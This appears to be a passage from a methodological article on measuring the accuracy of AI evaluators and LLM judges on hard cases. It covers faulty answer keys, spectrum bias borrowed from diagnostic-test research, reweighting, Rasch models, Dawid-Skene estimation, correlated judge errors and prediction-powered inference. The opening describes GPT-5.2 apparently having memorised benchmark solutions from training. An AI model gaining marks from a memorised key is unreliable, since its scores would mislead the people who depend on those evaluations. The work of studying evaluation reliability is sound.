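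Models can also learn the mistakes in a published key during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the software had introduced this parameter in about version 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model had seen relevant material in training. GPT-5.2 was solving tasks, but a model that judges solutions could also gain marks if it had memorized a faulty key.

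A judge that has the reference answer in its prompt is even more likely to repeat the key's mistakes, because it is usually instructed to treat the reference as correct. To test whether such a judge can recognise a correct answer when the key is wrong, a developer needs verdicts from someone who did not rely on that key.

### How key errors interact with spectrum bias

Easy gold items usually have reliable keys, but scores on them overstate an evaluator's accuracy on hard cases. Adding hard items should fix this, but if many of those items have wrong keys, the scores will understate a good evaluator's accuracy on hard cases, unless the evaluator makes the same mistakes as the keys.

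An evaluator that is right on 90% of cases at every level of difficulty will score 90% on easy items if all their keys are correct, but 66% on hard items if 30% of their keys are wrong. The 24-point gap comes entirely from errors in the key, though it looks like a spectrum effect.

The two errors, too few hard items and wrong verdicts on them, can also cancel out. Suppose another evaluator is right on 95% of easy cases and 85% of hard ones. If 60% of the target cases are hard, its true accuracy on the target cases is 89%. With the same faulty key, it scores 64% on hard gold items, so a gold set with 19% hard items would also give an overall score of 89%. Correcting the verdicts without adding hard items would raise the score to 93%, four points above its true accuracy.

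Real comparisons of easy and hard items have the same problem. In RubricEval, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell 28 points, from 84% on the easy subset to 56% on the hard one, but human labelers disagreed with 15% of the recorded answers in a sample from across the benchmark. Suppose the labelers were right and GPT-4o's mistakes were unrelated to the errors in the key. If the wrong answers were spread evenly, solving the agreement formula for GPT-4o's true accuracy gives about 99% on the easy subset and 59% on the hard one. If they were all in the hard subset, the figures would be 84% and 71%. The true drop could therefore be anywhere from 13 to 40 points, depending on which items have the wrong answers.

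## Methods for estimating accuracy on hard cases

The most dependable way to estimate an evaluator's accuracy on hard cases is to draw a random sample of them and obtain trusted answers. This is slow and expensive, so researchers have developed methods that need fewer trusted answers but rely on stronger assumptions.

### Sampling the target cases

Medical researchers try to prevent spectrum bias by enrolling every patient who arrives with the relevant symptoms, or a random sample of them. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that a report on a diagnostic test should include. These include whether the participants were a consecutive, random or convenience series, how severe the disease was in those who had it, which other conditions the rest had, and how the researchers handled indeterminate results.

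These items have close equivalents for gold sets. A builder can report how the cases were drawn, how subtle the wrong answers are, how many correct answers look odd, and what happened to the cases that experts could not settle.

STARD covers only reporting. Reviewers use a separate tool, QUADAS, to judge how far a study's design may have biased its results. With QUADAS-2, they check whether the researchers enrolled a consecutive or random sample, avoided a case-control design and avoided inappropriate exclusions.

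A study that enrolls consecutive patients can still overestimate a test's accuracy if they all have a settled diagnosis. Some studies of an antibody test for rheumatoid arthritis enrolled only such patients, and found a higher sensitivity than studies that included patients whose diagnosis was still in doubt. A gold set built by taking every tenth item from an archive of resolved cases has the same problem. Excluding patients with obvious warning signs can instead make a test look less accurate than it is.

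In *QUADAS-3*, Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026) add a step in which reviewers first describe an ideal trial for their question, then compare real studies with it. The builder of a gold set could likewise describe the ideal sample of target cases before checking which items are available.

Checklists have had some effect on what researchers report. According to *Quality and Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in TB, HIV and Malaria*, only 28 of 90 studies from 2004 to 2006 described how they had sampled participants. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy?* found that the share of articles in *Radiology* that did so rose from 22 of 39 in 2015 to 25 of 27 in 2019, after the journal made the STARD checklist mandatory. This shows that reporting of sampling methods improved, but the samples themselves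 may or may not have.

### Paying for answers or waiting for them

Hard cases need more expert time than easy ones. Newman and Kohn (2020), in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, describe a contest to detect cancer in 129 lymph node slides. Eleven pathologists spent about two hours each, less than a minute per slide, and had an average AUROC of 0.81. Another pathologist spent 30 hours on the same slides and reached 0.97. Although this is only one person, the gap suggests that quick expert labels can make a poor gold set.

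Sometimes an organisation can wait and see what happens, but the wait may be long. *QUADAS-2* gives the example of scans for early multiple sclerosis, where researchers need about ten years of follow-up to be confident that everyone who will develop the disease has done so.

Outcomes are also often known only for work the evaluator accepted. A funder sees the results of the research plans it funds and seldom learns how the rejected ones would have turned out. Newman and Kohn call the medical version of this problem partial verification bias. Suppose an organisation learns the outcomes of all 86 accepted answers in the first section's table, but only half of the 14 rejected ones. The evaluator's correct-acceptance rate will appear to be 76/78, or 97%, instead of 95%, and its error-detection rate 5/15, or 33%, instead of 50%. The funder could avoid this by funding a few rejected plans chosen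 at random.

The number of hard cases determines how precise the estimate is. The table assumes that the evaluator is right on 60% of hard cases and that 10% of the target cases are hard.

| Hard cases with trusted answers | 95% margin of error | Target cases to label if drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±17.5 points | 300 |
| 100 | ±9.6 points | 1,000 |
| 300 | ±5.5 points | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | 10,000 |

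With 30 hard cases, the interval for the evaluator's accuracy runs from about 42% to 78%, so the evaluator could be worse than a coin toss or fairly good. If an expert needs three hours for each answer, 300 hard cases take 900 hours.

A builder who can recognise hard cases in advance can label enough of them without also labelling thousands of easy ones. From 10,000 target cases, the builder could label 300 of the 1,000 hard ones and 100 of the 9,000 easy ones. Each labelled hard case then represents about 3.3 target cases and each easy one 90, so weighting them by those numbers gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy on the whole set.

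People often check the interval as labels come in and stop once it looks decisive, which can also make the results misleading. In simulations from *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026), ordinary 95% intervals checked after every case contained the true value every time in only 53.5% of runs. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% of runs, but they were wider.

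### Grading difficulty and reweighting

Reweighting estimates an evaluator's accuracy on the target cases from an existing gold set with a different mix of cases. The builder sorts the gold items and target cases into levels of difficulty, measures the evaluator's accuracy on the gold items at each level, and averages the results, weighting each level by its share of the target cases.

The difficulty measure has to work on target cases, whose answers nobody knows yet. The pass rate, which is the share of models that answer a case correctly, is therefore usable only where software can check the answers. A builder can instead measure how often several models disagree on a case, or how long experts take to answer it. Ambiguity also increases both measures, and experts take longer when there is more material to read.

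Disagreement between models predicts errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge 1,000 of the sentence pairs that Nie and colleagues had relabelled using 100 annotators per pair. The models' majority verdict matched the human majority on 90.9% of the 319 items where all nine agreed, and on 63.1% of the rest. But all nine models were wrong on 51 items, and a gold-set builder who relied on disagreement would class many of those as easy.

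Features of the text are less reliable signs of difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured the difficulty of questions from the results of thousands of models and compared it with features that people associate with difficulty. Harder questions tended to have longer answers in the competition mathematics set MATH (correlation 0.56) but shorter ones in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (−0.28). The number of reasoning steps predicted difficulty in GSM8K (0.49) but not in MATH (−0.08).

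Reweighting assumes that the evaluator is equally accurate on gold items and target cases of the same difficulty. This can fail if the hard gold items are the ones that experts could settle. Suppose an evaluator is right on 70% of the hard cases that experts can settle and 50% of those they can't, and the hard target cases contain equal numbers of each. Reweighting will use 70% for the hard cases when the true figure is 60%. Labelling a small random sample of target cases and comparing the result with the reweighted estimate tests the assumption directly, though it can't cover cases that nobody can settle.

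Developers can also apply the idea to the correction for judge error that Lee and colleagues describe. That correction uses one correct-acceptance rate, s, and one error-detection rate, t, for every case. If the rates on the new cases are really s* and t*, and θ is the true share of correct answers, Ameur and colleagues show that the corrected figure will be wrong by

B = [θ(s* − s) + (1 − θ)(t − t*)] / (s + t − 1)

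In the first section's example, where only the error-detection rate changed, from 0.50 to 0.25, the formula gives an error of 0.20 × 0.25/0.45, or about 11 percentage points. Estimating s and t separately at each difficulty level removes this bias if each level has enough correct and wrong gold items and if s and t are the same for gold and target cases within that level.

Finer levels make it harder to get enough labelled successes and failures in each one. Ameur and colleagues simulated AI agents' work in 48 categories, defined by length, type of task and use of tools, and required at least five successes and five failures in each. With 600 labelled cases, 21% of the target cases fell in categories that met this requirement, compared with 80% when there were 4,800 labelled cases.

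Reweighting can't supply information about a level with no gold items. In another example from the same paper, a fifth of an agent's work was of a kind missing from the gold set. From the data, the agent's success rate could only be placed between 44.5% and 64.5%, a range as wide as the missing share, as in Manski's bounds. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the judge's error rates from short pieces of work to the missing kind gave 43.1%, which is below that range.

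### Modelling evaluators and items together

Item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare students who sat different questions, estimates how able each person is and how difficult each question is at the same time. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which Cong and colleagues applied to ratings of summaries. For verdicts that are either right or wrong, the probability that an evaluator with ability θ judges an item of difficulty β correctly is

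P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − β)</sup>)

Many evaluators first judge a large set of items with known answers, and software finds the evaluator abilities and item difficulties that best fit the results. A new evaluator can then judge a smaller set, and the fitted model predicts its accuracy on the other items.

The prediction depends on the assumption that one number describes an evaluator's ability. In the earlier example, the novice was right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, so the hard cases are 2.54 units more difficult on this scale. The careless expert was right on 90% of easy cases. Given the same 2.54-unit gap, the model predicts that the expert will be right on 42% of hard cases, but the true figure is 75%. The prediction is too low because the expert's careless errors on easy cases lower the ability estimate. Anyone with trusted answers to some hard cases can check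 for this problem by comparing predicted and actual accuracy on them.

Kordi and colleagues estimated question difficulty by fitting the Rasch model to the results of 4,354 to 5,870 language models on each of six question sets. The estimates carried over to newer models from the Qwen3 family, whose accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest. This is weaker evidence that the estimates would carry over to evaluators, since a question that is hard to answer can be easy to check.

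The model also requires a correct answer key, because it will classify an item with a wrong recorded answer as very hard. If strong evaluators "miss" an item more often than weak ones do, its recorded answer may be wrong.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Statisticians can estimate evaluators' accuracy from their verdicts alone. The best-known method comes from Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979:

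1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each evaluator's error rates against the provisional answers.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to evaluators who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Patterns of agreement among evaluators can provide enough information to estimate their error rates without knowing which items are correct. Three evaluators who accept or reject each item can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: two error rates for each evaluator and the share of items that are correct. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two diagnostic tests are enough if researchers use them in two populations with different rates of disease, which gives six independent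 numbers and six unknowns.

Hui and Walter's method assumes that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations. A spectrum effect breaks that assumption, so using an easy set and a hard set as the two populations would be a mistake.

Both methods also assume that evaluators' errors are independent given the true answer. Suppose two evaluators are each right with probability a, whether the answer they are judging is right or wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so 82% agreement implies that each is right 90% of the time, assuming both do better than chance. But if their errors are correlated, they could also reach 82% agreement by both being right on 51% of cases and both wrong on 31%. Each would then be right on only 60% of cases (51% plus half of the remaining 18%), but the estimate would still be 90%.

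Kohli's experiment suggests that language models share many errors. The nine judges came from seven companies, and the average correlation between two judges' errors on the first dataset was φ = 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

n<sub>eff</sub> = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

By the same formula, a panel of similar judges, however large, could not be worth more than about 2.6 (1/0.391) independent judges. The table shows the panel's accuracy with a majority vote and with Dawid and Skene's method, and the accuracy a majority vote would have had if the judges had erred independently. AlphaNLI, like MNLI and SNLI, tests reasoning about short texts, and RewardBench tests choices between two responses.

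| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene's method | Best single judge | Majority vote of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Some of the shared "errors" on the first three datasets may be defensible readings of ambiguous items. But the effective number of judges was only 2.67 on the MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, whose answers are fixed. Choosing judges from different companies didn't prevent correlated errors, since the two judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike.

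Kohli concludes that shared difficulty explains only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which is a poor guide to which items are hard for models. Difficulty specific to models could explain more of the shortfall. Either way, the correlation between the judges' errors violates the methods' assumption that those errors are uncorrelated.

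Asking one model several times doesn't provide independent verdicts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlation between repeated verdicts on the same item for every model and prompt it examined. Because of this correlation, the standard method gave biased and overconfident estimates. The paper adds a parameter that accounts for correlation between a single model's repeated verdicts, but not for mistakes that different models share.

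Weak dependence between judges causes smaller errors in the estimates. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues with three judges, the average error in an agent's estimated success rate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' errors became more correlated. But the strength of the dependence can't be estimated from three judges' verdicts alone, because they supply only seven numbers and the model already has seven unknowns. Comparing a sample of unanimous cases with trusted answers is a better check for dependence. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was wrong on 9.1% of unanimous items, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

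Ranking models requires weaker assumptions than estimating their accuracy. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, prove that a judge that marks answers right or wrong can rank models correctly without an answer key if its error rates are the same for every model and it is more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. The models' true scores generally can't be recovered from its marks, and with three or more possible marks even the ranking can be impossible to recover. The assumption of equal error rates is doubtful, because Zhou and colleagues found that judges caught far fewer of the strong models' mistakes.

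### Adding judge verdicts to a few trusted labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of expert labels with a large set of judge verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts 86% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 200 similar answers, experts accept 78% and the judge accepts 85%. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore about seven points too high, and the estimated share of correct answers is 86 − 7, or 79%.

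The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, as long as the expert labels are right and the labelled answers are drawn at random from the same population as the rest. If they come from an easy gold set, the seven-point correction reflects easier cases than the ones being evaluated. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines the two kinds of label by constrained maximum likelihood instead, but it also treats both sets as random samples.

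How much the evaluator's verdicts help depends on the correlation ρ between them and the true answers. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that no unbiased method can make n expert labels worth more than n/(1 − ρ²) labels, however many verdicts the evaluator gives. The proof covers methods that use only the labels and verdicts, without modelling how these depend on the question. For the evaluator in the first section's table, ρ is 0.52, so its verdicts can make 200 expert labels worth at most about 274.

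Their main result is that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test answers correctly. The judge's verdicts can then at most double the value of the expert labels. High agreement alone doesn't help, since a judge that accepts everything a strong model writes will also agree with the truth often.

In practice, the gains were usually smaller. Dorner and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges on MMLU, and the value of the labels more than doubled only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A better judge raises the limit, and one that makes half as many mistakes as the model under test could make each label worth up to four. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. The limit may not apply to tasks that are much easier to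 check than to do.

The same theorem applies when a second judge assesses an evaluator's verdicts to help estimate the evaluator's accuracy on hard cases. Suppose the evaluator is right on 60% of hard cases and the second judge is no more accurate. Adding the second judge's verdicts to 30 expert labels could at best make the estimate as precise as one from 60 expert labels, which would reduce the margin of error from 17.5 to 12.4 points. A much more accurate second judge would help more, but the organisation should then probably use that judge as the evaluator.

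Ameur and colleagues use a version in which experts can check some kinds of case more often than others. If experts check one in ten cases of a certain kind, each correction to those cases counts ten times, which keeps the overall estimate unbiased. In a test with four partly simulated agents, correcting every agent's score with the same error rates left scores wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Random expert checks kept the bias below 0.3 points.

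Those checks used labels that were correct by construction. Real experts make mistakes on hard cases, and the method would treat those mistakes as correct labels. Checking the most uncertain cases more often brought only a modest gain. In a related simulation, checking every kind of case equally often gave a variance about 8% above the lowest possible.

### Extrapolating from easier cases

When experts can label only easier cases, an evaluator trained on those cases may still work on harder ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained reward models on easier problems and used them to assess solutions to harder ones. Some of the reward models assessed only the final result, and others assessed each step. Using these models improved the solvers' results on the harder problems, and the paper concludes that evaluators can remain effective on problems harder than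 those they were trained on.

In related work on models that solve problems, Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. They also saw signs that training on easy questions helps less when the test questions are much harder than the training questions.

Kordi and colleagues found less transfer. They divided each of six sets of questions into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Improvements were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models ended up worse than before training. The results may differ partly because the studies measured difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues relied partly on human measures such as school grade, so their "hard" questions probably included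 many that models find easy. Kordi and colleagues trained models to answer questions, so their results don't contradict the finding about reward models.

Success in training is a poor measure of an evaluator's accuracy, because even a weak evaluator can improve a solver's results. Suppose a solver gets 40% of hard problems right and produces two independent answers to each. Both will be right 16% of the time, and exactly one will be right 48% of the time. An evaluator that picks the right answer from 60% of those mixed pairs raises the share of problems solved to 0.16 + 0.48 × 0.60, or about 45%. This is a useful gain, even though the evaluator is wrong on 40% of the pairs where its choice matters.

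These experiments also had trusted answers to the hard problems, so the researchers could tell that the results had improved. A developer whose evaluator judges research plans has no such answers, but can hide the hardest gold items, predict the evaluator's accuracy on them from the easier ones, and compare the prediction with the measured accuracy. An accurate prediction makes it more plausible that the trend continues for slightly harder cases, but the target cases may be much harder than anything in the gold set.

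Accuracy can fall sharply over such a gap. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of expert-labelled records of AI agents using websites. On the shortest third of the records, three judges accepted 84% to 88% of the successful attempts. On the longest third, which included attempts that had reached a length limit, they accepted 18% to 48%. Length may not be the only cause, but a developer with labels for only the short records would not have detected the drop.
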